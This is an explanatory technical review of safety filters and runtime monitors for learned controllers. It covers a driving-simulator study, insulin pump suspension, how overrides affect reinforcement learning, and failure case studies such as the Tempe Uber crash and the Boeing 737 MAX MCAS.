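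The drivers raced a powerful car around the Silverstone circuit against one slower opponent. Twenty-nine of the 83 drivers had a smallest-correction filter, 29 had a last-moment override and 25 had no filter. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes under their group's condition, and another five minutes without help. Before the middle session, the researchers told all three groups only that they might receive AI assistance.

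Both filters used the same neural network to estimate the safety margin as a reachability value, based on the distance to the track edge or the other car, whichever was closer. The researchers trained the network and a backup policy together in the simulator for more than three weeks, but did not prove either safe.

The last-moment override was a least-restrictive filter, so the backup took over only when the estimated margin reached zero. The smallest-correction filter's commands had to meet the condition

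next margin ≥ 0.7 × current margin.

The simulator applied this rule 30 times a second, so the margin could still shrink by 97% in a third of a second. The filter was not especially cautious, since it only prevented the margin from vanishing all at once.

In theory, this filter could choose any combination of steering, throttle and brake. When the researchers let it search all of them, errors in the network led to too many failures. They therefore restricted the search to 2,000 points on the line between the driver's command and the backup's. Each point is a weighted average of the two commands, so in practice the filter was very close to the optimal interpolation of van Wijk and colleagues. The researchers did not test blending with a fixed formula for the weight, the method used on the X-62.

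The table compares the smallest-correction filter with the alternatives in the middle session. "Significant" means a difference this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the groups did not really differ.

| Measure | Compared with last-moment override | Compared with no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the track | No significant difference | Significantly less often |
| Collisions | No significant difference | No significant difference |
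| Jerk | Significantly lower | No significant difference |
| Drivers' sense of control | Significantly stronger | No significant difference |
| How smooth the drive felt | Significantly smoother | No significant difference |
| Satisfaction | Significantly higher | Significantly higher |

The smallest-correction filter intervened during 30.3% of the session, compared with 19.7% for the last-moment override, but it changed the drivers' inputs less. The average change was 0.184 with the filter and 0.305 with the override, on a scale that combines steering, throttle and brake, each running from −1 to 1. If these averages include the time without interventions, as the paper's description suggests, the average change during interventions was about 0.6 with the filter and 1.5 with the override.

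Drivers apparently minded a few large corrections more than many small ones. Those with the last-moment override felt less in control when they used it in the middle session than they had in the first session, without help. The override left them alone for longer, but they did not feel freer, which is a problem for the idea that a filter is least restrictive if it intervenes as late as possible.

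The safety results are less useful for choosing between the filters. Oh and colleagues report close to zero failures with the smallest-correction filter. This was fewer than with the override, but the difference was not significant. With 29 drivers in each group and so few failures, the study could have missed a real difference.

Collisions were also hard to measure fairly. The researchers could not control the opponent's car and had not trained the network to handle deliberate attacks from it. Many drivers overtook in unsuitable places and then left the track because they were going too fast, which may have prevented some collisions.

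Drivers rated the last-moment override as significantly less predictable than no assistance. However, the unassisted group was rating an AI assistant that did not exist and so could hardly surprise them, which weakens the comparison. The paper reports no significant difference in predictability between the two real filters.

The questionnaire was also an unreliable measure of predictability. Each topic had one positive and one negative statement, so a driver who agreed with "The AI Assistant's actions were predictable" should have disagreed that its actions were sometimes surprising. The researchers measured this consistency with Cronbach's alpha, for which 0.7 is a common minimum. Sense of control scored 0.716 and smoothness 0.775, but predictability scored only 0.175. Perhaps drivers found the assistant predictable in general but surprising at times, in which case the two statements were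 not opposites.

Both filters were probably less surprising in the simulator than they would be in a car. Arrows on the screen showed the direction and size of every correction. The seat did not move, so drivers could see a jerk and feel it in the steering wheel, but could not feel the acceleration.

Neither filter made a significant difference to lap times. In the final session, drivers who had used either filter became slightly slower after losing it, while the unassisted group kept improving. The drivers who lost a filter may have come to rely on it, but this difference was not significant either.

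In a separate test, Oh and colleagues replaced the human driver with a learned policy trained to overtake. They varied the 0.7 in the filter's condition from 0 to 0.9 and let the policy race for ten minutes at each of ten settings. Higher values made the driving smoother but changed the policy's commands more. A setting of 0.7 scored best overall when the researchers gave equal weight to the size of the changes, the smoothness of the commands and the jerk. Engineers supervising a learned policy might reasonably choose different weights, since there is no human driver to be bothered by losing control.

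### Stopping insulin or reducing it

An insulin pump gives people with type 1 diabetes a continuous supply of insulin, which lowers blood glucose. Too much insulin can cause confusion, seizures or unconsciousness. Doctors count a glucose level below 70 mg/dL as low and one below 54 mg/dL as seriously low. For the pump, the nominal command is the programmed dose and the backup's command is zero insulin.

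This backup works slowly, because insulin already delivered keeps acting for hours. Early systems still waited until glucose was low before stopping the pump. Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013), in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, tested one such system in a three-month trial with 247 people. The system reduced a combined measure of the depth and duration of low glucose at night by 37.5%, compared with a pump and glucose sensor that did not stop insulin automatically.

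*Predictive suspension* stops the insulin earlier. The system in the PROLOG trial, which Forlenza, Li and colleagues published in 2018, stopped delivery if it predicted a glucose level below 80 mg/dL within 30 minutes. The 103 participants used a pump with this function for three weeks and one without it for another three. They spent a median of 2.6% of the time below 70 mg/dL with predictive suspension and 3.2% without it, or about 37 minutes a day instead of 46. Stopping the insulin did not raise average glucose.

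The pump can also reduce insulin gradually. Hughes, Patek and colleagues (2010) proposed such a method, which they called "brakes", and tested it on simulated patients. It uses the rule

delivered insulin = programmed insulin / (1 + k × risk),

where the risk is zero at safe glucose levels and rises as glucose falls, and k sets how strongly the pump responds. This is blending with a backup command of zero. The backup's share is

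λ = k × risk / (1 + k × risk),

so if k × risk is 1, the pump delivers half the programmed dose, and if it is 3, a quarter. The share never quite reaches 1. The safety theorem for blending therefore does not apply, although a very small dose may be harmless in practice.

Control-IQ, which many people now use, combines both approaches. It reduces insulin when it predicts somewhat low glucose and stops it when predicted glucose falls below 70 mg/dL. This resembles AutoSafe, which blends the two commands but keeps a hard override for the boundary. Unlike the brakes method, Control-IQ also gives extra insulin when it predicts high glucose.

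Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) compared Control-IQ with an ordinary pump and sensor in a six-month trial with 168 people. Control-IQ reduced the time below 70 mg/dL by 0.88 percentage points, or about 13 minutes a day. It also increased the time in the target range (70 to 180 mg/dL) by 11 percentage points. The 13-minute reduction is not directly comparable with the nine minutes in PROLOG because the trials had different participants and lengths.

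A later trial by Brown, Beck and colleagues (2020), *Glycemic Outcomes of Use of CLC Versus PLGS in Type 1 Diabetes*, compared Control-IQ with predictive suspension. The 109 participants had already used Control-IQ for six months. The researchers randomly assigned 54 of them to continue with it and 55 to switch to a pump whose only automatic adjustment was to suspend insulin. After 13 weeks, time below 54 mg/dL differed by only 0.04 percentage points between the groups. The Control-IQ group spent 5.9 percentage points more time in the target range, mainly because they spent less time with high glucose.

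This trial directly compares the two kinds of system, but it does not isolate the effect of their different overrides. Control-IQ did better on high glucose, which it treats by adding insulin, so its gradual dose reduction probably did not cause the advantage. A cleaner test would give both groups the same predictions and rules for adding insulin, and vary only whether the pump reduced the dose gradually or stopped it at a threshold.

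## How do overrides affect an agent that is still learning?

A reinforcement learning agent improves by connecting its commands with the rewards that follow. An override disrupts this connection because the machine executes a command the agent did not choose. The monitor keeps the machine safe during training, but the agent may learn slowly or learn a policy that works only while the monitor is on.

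### Different proposals, same outcome

Most learning controllers for robots use an *actor-critic* method. The actor is the nominal policy, and the critic is a second network that estimates how much reward will follow each command. Training adjusts the actor's commands to raise the critic's estimate.

Suppose the cart has accelerated for two cycles under model predictive shielding, so it is moving at 4.2 m/s with a margin of 36 cm. The monitor now rejects any command above about −0.14 m/s² and brakes fully instead. Proposals of +1, 0 and −0.1 m/s² therefore all lead to the same next state and the same reward, although −0.1 is almost acceptable and +1 is far from it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing*. An accurate critic gives all three proposals the same value, so the actor cannot learn from the critic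 which way to adjust its proposals.

Making the filter differentiable does not solve the problem by itself. A filter is differentiable if the training program can calculate how the executed command responds to a small change in the proposal. With a smallest-correction filter on the cart, the executed command stays at the permitted limit whenever the filter is active, so the response is zero. On a machine with several controls, the actor can still learn from changes along the limit, but not from changes towards or away from it.

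Under blending, raising the proposal by 0.1 m/s² raises the executed command by 0.1 × (1 − λ) m/s². If λ is 0.75, the command rises by a quarter of the change in the proposal. The change has no effect only when the backup has full control (λ = 1).

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of training with a smallest-correction filter. One treats the filter as part of the environment, and the other builds it into the policy as a differentiable last layer. They prove that the best achievable performance is the same for both, but in their experiments aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy. When the filter is part of the environment, the critic must learn its effect from data, and errors in the critic's estimate can add enough slope to the flat region to give the actor a gradient.

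*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that aliasing in the environment, where the filter gives the same result for different commands, can stop learning altogether. If this happens across much of the command range early in training, the critic learns that the choice of command makes no difference, and the actor stops improving.

### Repairing the learning signal

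One remedy is to record the executed command in the training data instead of the proposed one. The agent then learns from what the machine did, but gets no information about the commands the filter rejected.

Whether an agent can learn from the executed commands depends on its learning algorithm. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) compared two common algorithms in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. Soft actor-critic (SAC) can learn from commands of any origin, while proximal policy optimization (PPO) learns from commands its current policy has just chosen. After training on executed commands in a pendulum task with a maximum score of 1,000, SAC scored about 984 whether or not the filter was on during testing. PPO scored 851 with the filter and 307 without it, and it never docked in a simulated spacecraft docking task.

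Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the interventions kept PPO from exploring alternatives. Another likely cause is that PPO computes its updates as if its own policy had chosen every recorded command, including those the backup chose.

A second remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the filter intervenes. A common choice is

penalty = w × (proposed command − executed command)²,

where w sets the strength. Suppose the filter limits the cart to −0.5 m/s² and w is 1. A proposal of −0.4 then has a penalty of 0.01, a proposal of 0 has 0.25 and a proposal of +1 has 2.25. The machine still does the same thing in all three cases, but the critic's estimate now rises towards the permitted commands. A constant penalty would be less informative, because it would show only that the filter had intervened.

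The penalty also changes the task. If the best route runs close to a boundary, an agent with a large penalty may learn to avoid the boundary and get a worse result. Engineers therefore have to tune the penalty weight w.

The third remedy is to make the override differentiable and restore the missing signal. Markgraf and colleagues describe an extra training term that pulls the proposal towards the nearest safe command. In their illustration, this term brings the policy only to the edge of the safe commands, even if the best command lies well inside. They propose a separate critic that estimates the penalties for future corrections. With suitable repairs, the differentiable version matched or outperformed the penalized environment version on a range of tasks.

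### AutoSafe against hard switching

AutoSafe, the blending method whose weight has a learned steepness, uses the differentiable approach. Cao and colleagues compared it with several other methods on their four simulated tasks, using five random seeds for each. All the methods in the table below learn with SAC. Each entry gives the average return (higher is better), followed by the average number of safety violations.

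| Method | Pole on a cart | Glucose control | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 478.6 / 74.4 | −155.0 / 24.4 | 0.6 / 2,437 | 601.5 / 1,896 |
| Hard switching | 384.5 / 0 | −124.0 / 0 | 17.5 / 50 | 1,880.5 / 0.2 |
| Barrier filter | 448.2 / 43.8 | −143.4 / 13.4 | 132.4 / 877 | 12.9 / 17,502 |
| Blending tuned for reward (AdaLam) | 473.7 / 39.8 | −384.1 / 0 | 88.8 / 47,150 | 477.4 / 961 |
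| AutoSafe | 477.7 / 0 | −131.2 / 0 | 740.8 / 0 | 2,015.2 / 0 |

AutoSafe's clearest success was on the quadrotor, which had to fly to a target inside a box of airspace and hardly learned to do so with hard switching. On the four-legged robot, which had to carry a virtual package over uneven ground, AutoSafe's lead was too small to show which method was better. Its return had a standard deviation of 758 between runs, more than five times that lead, and hard switching did better at a more cautious threshold.

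Hard switching scored slightly better on glucose control, by about twice the standard deviation between runs. Neither method had violations, but only glucose below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL counts as one. The lower limit is far below the level dangerous for patients, so the lack of violations is little evidence that patients would be safe.

Cao and colleagues attribute the failure on the quadrotor to frequent, abrupt interventions. These make the data jump between the learning policy's movements and the backup's, so the critic has more trouble fitting the data. In the hard-switching runs, the critic's error grew during training.

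The comparison does not isolate the effect of a better learning signal, because blending also changes how the agent explores. SAC adds random variation to its commands, and blending shrinks the standard deviation to 1 − λ of its usual size. If λ is 0.75, the executed commands vary only a quarter as much, so the agent tries fewer risky commands near the boundary. The backup also helps steer the machine before it reaches the threshold. Either effect could have improved the results on its own. The paper's description of hard switching includes no penalty for interventions, and adding one might have closed some of the gap.

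### When the backup has a different goal

A separate experiment varied how much the task conflicted with the backup. The backup always balanced the pole with the cart at position 0. The learning policy had to balance it at 0, 0.1 or 0.2 m.

With hard switching, the filter at first intervened less and less often. For the targets at 0.1 and 0.2 m, this improvement stopped after about 20,000 steps, around when the critic's error rose sharply. AutoSafe kept reducing the backup's share of control and performed well at all three targets. This is better evidence that hard switching can disrupt learning, because only the conflict changed while the machine stayed the same. It still does not separate the effect of the learning signal from that of reduced exploration.

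Cao and colleagues also trained AutoSafe on a physical cart with a pole. A small onboard computer ran the policy 50 times a second, while a remote workstation periodically sent updated versions. Over three runs, the cart stayed safe, its performance improved and the backup's share of control fell. The experiment shows that the method is fast enough for real hardware, but it did not compare the method with hard switching.

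### A blending weight tuned for reward

AdaLam also blends a learned command with a safe one, but it adjusts the weight only to improve task performance. The safe command's weight need not reach 1 at the boundary, so the safety theorem for blending does not apply.

On the quadrotor, AdaLam averaged about 47,000 violations, far more than SAC without a filter. It also had 961 on the four-legged robot. On the cart, it averaged 39.8 violations over five runs, with a standard deviation of 89.0, which implies that all 199 violations happened in one run. A few runs without violations would therefore have been poor evidence that the method was safe.

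Cao and colleagues tried several ways of setting AdaLam's weight. The machine stayed safe at first, when the backup had almost full control. As they reduced the backup's share on a schedule, violations became frequent, and the policy could learn little from the resulting data. When they let the program learn the weight, the policy explored poorly and hardly improved. AutoSafe's safety and performance therefore depend on both blending and a weight tied to the safety margin.

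### Does filtering limit the best achievable performance?

In theory, it need not. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that an agent can learn under a filter and still reach the performance of the best safe policy. Apart from technical conditions, they assume that:

- The filter is perfect. It changes a command only if that command could take the machine out of the largest possible recoverable set, and its replacement always keeps the machine inside.
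- Every training run starts inside this set.
- The environment, the rewards and the filter follow the same rules throughout training.
- The rewards cannot be arbitrarily large or small.

The central step of the proof is that the machine can execute exactly the safe commands, because a perfect filter leaves every safe command unchanged and turns every other command into a safe one. The best proposal therefore leads to the best safe command. In the cart's third cycle, for example, aliasing gives the agent many ways to request full braking, but the agent can still choose any safe acceleration, from −1 to about −0.14 m/s².

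The theorem also guarantees that a learning algorithm that would converge without a filter converges with one, provided that its usual conditions still hold, such as enough exploration. It covers both hard switching and smallest-correction filters, because the perfect filter may choose any safe replacement. It does not cover ordinary blending, which also changes commands that are already safe. At a λ of 0.5, for instance, the cart cannot accelerate towards the wall, even where doing so would be safe.

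However, the theorem describes the end result of learning, not how long it takes, and a policy can fail to find an excellent solution that is available to it. Hard switching's poor results on the quadrotor therefore do not contradict the theorem. Those runs lasted one million steps, and the monitor let the nominal policy act in only part of an ellipsoid that was itself an approximation.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car that had to either reach a goal without hitting pillars or a wall, or drive quickly around a circle inside a square wall. They used two hard-switching filters, one that relied on a learned safety value and one that simulated the backup before accepting a command. They ran each method with five random seeds.

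The simulating filter allowed no violations in either task. The filter with the learned value allowed some, but fewer than occurred without a filter. Policies trained with either filter performed at least as well as those trained without one. In the circle task, the simulating filter also made learning much faster, probably because it prevented many crashes from which the agent would have learned nothing useful about driving in a circle.

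Hard switching therefore does not always harm learning. The car was easier to protect than a quadrotor because it could end an escape by stopping, so its filter could leave the policy a large region to practise in, which the theorem also requires.

### Training with a filter and testing without it

The theorem requires the same filter to stay on after training. Suppose full braking is the best safe command in some state. A cart policy that proposes full acceleration there is still optimal under the filter, because the filter will brake anyway. The training reward doesn't penalize this proposal, but the cart will hit the wall if engineers remove the filter.

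Hamilton and colleagues studied this dependence by training 880 agents, with ten random seeds for each of 88 configurations, and testing each agent with the filter on and off. In the docking tasks, a spacecraft had to come within 20 m of another at no more than 0.2 m/s, while the filter enforced speed limits during the approach. The table shows average success rates for PPO with a hard-switching filter that simulated the backup.

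| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The agents became dependent on the filter in the two-dimensional docking task but not in the pendulum task. Even within one configuration, only some seeds produced dependent agents. The penalty made dependence less likely but did not always prevent it.

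An agent can also succeed often at its task and still depend on the monitor to keep it within safety limits. In another set of two-dimensional docking runs, the monitor used a recoverable set computed in advance. When tested without the monitor, agents trained without a penalty docked in 83% of tests, but they broke a speed limit for an average of 155 time steps per test, and tests averaged only about 230 steps. Agents trained with the penalty docked in 89% of tests and averaged 1.2 violations.

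Hamilton and colleagues found that hard switching with a precomputed set was best for learning among the filters they compared. They argue that it intervenes late, which lets the agent collect more varied experience, while smallest-correction filters restrict the agent earlier. They did not test blending, so their findings do not directly conflict with AutoSafe's results. Where violations during training were acceptable, as in a simulator, penalizing them without using a filter worked at least as well.

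### Removing the filter

Engineers may want to remove a filter because it takes a lot of computation. In a team of robots, a smallest-correction filter that considers every pair needs each robot's position and proposed command, and the number of constraints grows with the square of the team's size. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) found that the filter took 16.9 milliseconds per decision for 20 robots, a third of the time available. A learned policy on each robot took 0.6 milliseconds.

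They trained policies for three simulated robots that had to cross an arena with four obstacles, then tested them with the filter removed. They also tested most of the policies, without retraining, on 16 robots with two obstacles. In the table, *imitation* means the policy also learned to copy the filter's commands in artificial situations close to a collision.

| Training method | Runs with a collision, 3 robots | Goals reached, 3 robots | Runs with a collision, 16 robots |
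|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |
| SAC with safety penalties | 44.0% | 11.4% | not given |
| Learning only from executed commands | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| SAC and imitation | 0% | 95.4% | 13.0% |
| Executed commands and imitation | 0% | 93.4% | 7.0% |
| Imitation only | 0% | 93.2% | 2.0% |

Gadipudi and colleagues identify two causes of the collisions. First, SAC's critic overvalues unsafe proposals because it attributes the good results of the filter's corrections to them. Learning only from executed commands avoids this, which fits the drop from 98.3% to 8.0%. Second, the filter keeps the robots out of near-collisions, so the training data contain almost no examples of how to escape from one. Near-collisions are common with 16 robots, and learning from executed commands alone no longer helps.

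Penalties reduced collisions, but the policy seldom reached a goal, even with the filter on. Every route through the crowded arena came close to something, so the policy learned to avoid most of them.

Imitation supplies the missing data without putting the robots in danger. The training program generates a state in which robots are close to each other or to an obstacle, calculates what the filter would do there and trains the policy to do the same. Copying the filter in every state would limit performance, because the copied commands come from a simple controller corrected by the filter. Adding reward-based learning let the policy improve on those commands, but it led to more collisions when there were 16 robots.

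Gadipudi and colleagues also prove that small copying errors need not build up. For robots that control their velocity directly, the filter lets a safety distance h shrink at a rate of at most α × h. If the policy exceeds this limit by at most ν and h starts at zero or more, h never falls below −ν/α. With α at 2 per second and ν at 0.1 m/s, the robot comes at most 5 cm too close. At that point, the filter's rule requires the distance to grow at 0.1 m/s, and the error can at most cancel this growth. A safety margin of more than 5 cm would therefore prevent a collision.

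The guarantee holds only if the error is limited in every state the robots visit, and training alone does not ensure this. For robots that control their acceleration, errors from using discrete time steps can also use up most of the reserve, so the researchers relied on tests. Their policies with local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 simulated runs, which is still compatible with a collision rate of about 1 in 600. On real quadrotors, 17 of 18 flights without a filter reached every goal without contact.

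An older approach repairs a policy after training. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (*Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, 2020) run the policy with its backup, add the resulting safe trajectories to the training data and retrain the policy to imitate them. They repeat this until the backup stops intervening or they reach a set number of rounds. Neural Simplex likewise retrains its controller on rejected commands. A refined version of the repair looks for safe trajectories that the original policy was most likely to produce, so that retraining preserves more of that policy's performance.

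Control can also pass to the learner gradually. Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2026), in *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique*, start with an existing policy that usually reaches the goal and let the learner act more and more often until it has full control. They derive a lower bound on the learner's chance of reaching the goal alone. The method does not enforce safety limits, so a learner with a good chance of reaching the goal could still crash on the way.

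Other researchers plan to keep the filter after training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) evaluates training methods by how well the policy and filter perform together, which makes the policy's dependence on the filter less of a concern. Haroon and colleagues treat this reliance as an advantage. Their policies choose how long to wait before the next control update, and the filter makes longer waits possible. Policies trained with the filter needed 21 to 46% fewer updates per run than policies trained without it. A reward based on a Lyapunov function could not replace the filter.

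## What happens when the monitor or the backup is wrong?

A safety filter's guarantee assumes that the sensors measure the machine's state correctly, the model predicts its motion accurately, the backup can recover from every state the monitor accepts, and each check finishes in time. If any of these assumptions fails, the filter may fail to prevent a crash, or it may take control when nothing is wrong.

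### The four failures on the cart

In the table, the cart starts 10 m from the wall at 4 m/s, and its nominal policy always accelerates. The hard switch is model predictive shielding, and the blend uses the exponential weight with β = 1 per metre. Both update ten times a second and stop the cart in time if nothing is wrong.

| Failure | Impact speed, hard switching | Impact speed, blending |
|---|---|---|
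| Sensor reads the wall 1 m too far away | 1.0 m/s | 1.4 m/s |
| Brakes deliver 0.8 m/s² instead of 1 | 1.7 m/s | 1.8 m/s |
| Backup coasts instead of braking | 4.2 m/s | 4.2 m/s |
| Monitor freezes for half a second | 2.5 m/s | 1.9 m/s |

**Wrong sensor reading.** The sensor error makes the margin look 1 m larger than it is. Blending uses almost all of the apparent margin, so the true margin falls to about −1 m. The hard switch does slightly better only because its last check happens to leave some apparent margin unused.

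Noise in the measured margin affects hard switching more than blending. If the hard switch has a threshold of 0.5 m and the measured margin varies by 5 cm either side of it, the command can jump between +1 and −1 m/s². With the same noise, the blended command varies by about 0.12 m/s². But if a sensor wrongly reports a margin of zero, both methods give the backup full control for as long as the fault lasts.

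Blending doesn't protect the cart if its brakes are weaker than the model assumes, even though it intervenes earlier than hard switching. During the blend, the nominal policy keeps using up the margin, so almost none is left when the backup takes full control.

Suppose the cart is standing 1 m from the wall, the nominal policy correctly commands zero acceleration, and a wiring error makes the backup accelerate towards the wall. Hard switching never uses the backup here, so the cart stays still. Blending gives the backup a 37% share, so the cart starts rolling, and the share grows until the cart hits the wall. The drawback of hard switching is that a backup that rarely acts can stay broken for months without anyone noticing.

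**Late check.** In the table, the monitor freezes after 0.1 seconds and the cart keeps executing its last command. Blending has already reduced the acceleration, so the blended cart hits at a lower speed. Both carts would stop in time if a missed update gave the backup full control, but this would cause the sudden takeover that blending is meant to avoid.

### A delayed response in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the seconds before the crash.

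The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to predict her path. It variously classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions whenever the classification changed. It therefore treated her as stationary or as traffic in the next lane. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

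The system then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres, a trade-off that comes with setting any threshold. During the delay, the system could recheck the hazard and the human operator could take over, but nothing alerted her that the delay had begun.

After the delay, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

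Uber had limited the car's deceleration to 7 m/s² and the rate at which deceleration could increase to 5 m/s³. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 m from the pedestrian when the delay began. Braking at the full 7 m/s² from that moment would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph, but with the limit on the rate of increase, it would have been roughly 30 to 35 mph. Such a limit makes driving smoother, but here it would have made emergency braking much less effective even without the delay.

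The car also had Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but this was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies told investigators that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the impact, avoiding a collision in 17 variations and reducing the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a separate test on a closed course, the standard car also avoided a dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

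That left the operator as the only backup. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. It also noted that people are bad at monitoring automation and become less attentive when it rarely fails. About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

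Blending based on the same predictions would not have solved the main problem, because the system detected no collision risk until the last moments. After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. Uber also removed the delay, allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and kept Volvo's system active. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash.

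### One faulty sensor on the 737 MAX

In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a conventional automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly overrode human pilots, not a learned controller. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020) explains that Boeing added MCAS to make the control column feel as heavy as regulations required in certain manoeuvres. When the wing met the air at a steep angle, MCAS moved a tail surface called the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down.

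MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of attack. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which draws on the preliminary accident reports, describes how that sensor gave wrong readings on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018. The sensor, on the left side, read about 20 degrees higher than the one on the right. MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, and the pilots used switches on their control wheels to reverse the movement. About five seconds after they stopped, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

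MCAS stopped while the flaps were extended, then acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots did not fully counter the last few commands, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, whatever its position. The FAA found that repeated commands could therefore move it too far for the pilots to compensate with the control column.

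A more gradual override would not have solved this problem. MCAS already moved the stabiliser over several seconds, but the false reading lasted for the whole flight, so the small movements added up.

On the same aircraft's previous flight, another crew had met the same fault, switched off the stabiliser's electric motor and landed safely. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 apparently did the same in March 2019, but the aircraft was still out of balance and they had to keep pulling on the control column. The flight data suggest the motor was later on again. MCAS then acted again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reports that Ethiopian investigators blamed repeated MCAS inputs in their 2022 final report, which the NTSB contested.

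Boeing had tested in a simulator how pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS command, but had not simulated a faulty sensor. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and alerts about speed and altitude. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond immediately, but the NTSB found that the pilots on all three flights did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

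The FAA required several changes before the aircraft could return to service. MCAS now compares the readings of two sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can act only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it must leave the pilots enough control to fly the aircraft with the column alone.

Limiting an override's power protects against false alarms but weakens its response to real danger. A weaker response was acceptable for MCAS because it was meant to improve handling. A safety filter for a learned controller may need full control, so it needs other protection against false alarms.

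### Margins that allow for errors

Subtracting a reserve from the measured margin, as in the earlier worst-case calculations, also protects against errors whose range is known. A reserve of 1 m prevents the first crash in the table. If the brakes may deliver as little as 0.8 m/s², the monitor must allow 10 m for the cart to stop from 4 m/s. The starting margin is then zero instead of 2 m, so the cart must brake at once.

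For disturbances such as wind, Abate and Coogan require a *robustly* forward invariant set, which the machine cannot leave under the backup policy as long as the disturbance stays within its assumed limits. If the disturbance has a linear effect and its possible values form a shape with flat sides, the monitor only has to check the corners of that shape instead of every possible disturbance. Wind with a minimum and maximum strength in each of two directions gives four corners.

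The guarantee holds only if the assumed limits are correct. If the brakes deliver only 0.7 m/s², a cart whose monitor is designed for 0.8 m/s² of braking still hits the wall at about 1.4 m/s.

Mehmood and colleagues calculated the possible future positions of seven simulated robots whose sensors were slightly inaccurate. This took about 1.5 milliseconds on a laptop, or 2 milliseconds when they replaced the sensor errors with small disturbances at every step. The region of possible positions grew over time because the robots followed a fixed list of commands, which could not correct for errors. A long escape that uses fixed commands therefore needs more free space than a short one.

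### Independent sensors

Comparing two sensors can reveal a fault, but not which sensor is wrong. MCAS can stop acting when its sensors disagree, because the pilots can fly without it. If a safety filter did the same, it would leave the system under the control of an untrusted controller. The filter needs a third sensor to show which reading is wrong, or a backup that works without the disputed reading. For example, a car can often brake without knowing its exact distance from an obstacle.

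The sensors must also fail independently. If a technician miscalibrates two sensors in the same way, they will agree on the wrong value. The faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was a replacement that had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair. The FAA had the sensor's repair instructions changed to include a final independent check.

### Proving the monitor correct

Errors in the monitor's own logic or code are another risk. Slagel and colleagues reduce the safety of a system with hard switching to three statements that engineers can prove with a computer's help:

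- The system starts in a safe state, and either the monitor's condition for leaving the nominal policy in control holds or the backup can safely take over.
- While the nominal policy is in control, the system stays safe until the next check. If the monitor's condition then fails, the backup can still take over safely.
- After any such takeover, the backup keeps the system safe.

The limit on the time between checks, mentioned earlier, comes from the second statement. The nominal policy can be a black box, but the proof requires limits on what it can do, such as a maximum speed in the drone examples.

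A proof covers only what engineers include in it. Rashid proved that his monitor for robots chooses the right action for the readings it receives, but the proof does not cover how the sensors produce those readings. Proving the MCAS code correct would probably not have prevented the crashes, because the main problems the FAA identified were in the design, such as the use of a single sensor. Code that followed this design perfectly would have had the same problems.

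### Keeping an escape that has already passed

Black-Box Simplex protects against a faulty backup by storing the last escape plan that passed the monitor's check. Sheikhi and colleagues call a plan permanently safe if it keeps the machine safe at every step under every disturbance that the model includes, even when the machine repeats the last command forever.

Suppose the cart has been moving for 0.1 seconds and the monitor accepts a plan to accelerate for one more cycle, brake for 42 cycles and then stand still. In the next cycle, a software fault makes the backup propose acceleration instead of braking. The monitor rejects the new plan, so the cart follows the rest of the stored plan and stops 36 cm from the wall, even though its backup has failed.

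Sheikhi and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe whatever the nominal and backup controllers propose, as long as it starts with a permanently safe plan and the monitor accepts only permanently safe plans. The proof is by induction, like the one for model predictive shielding.

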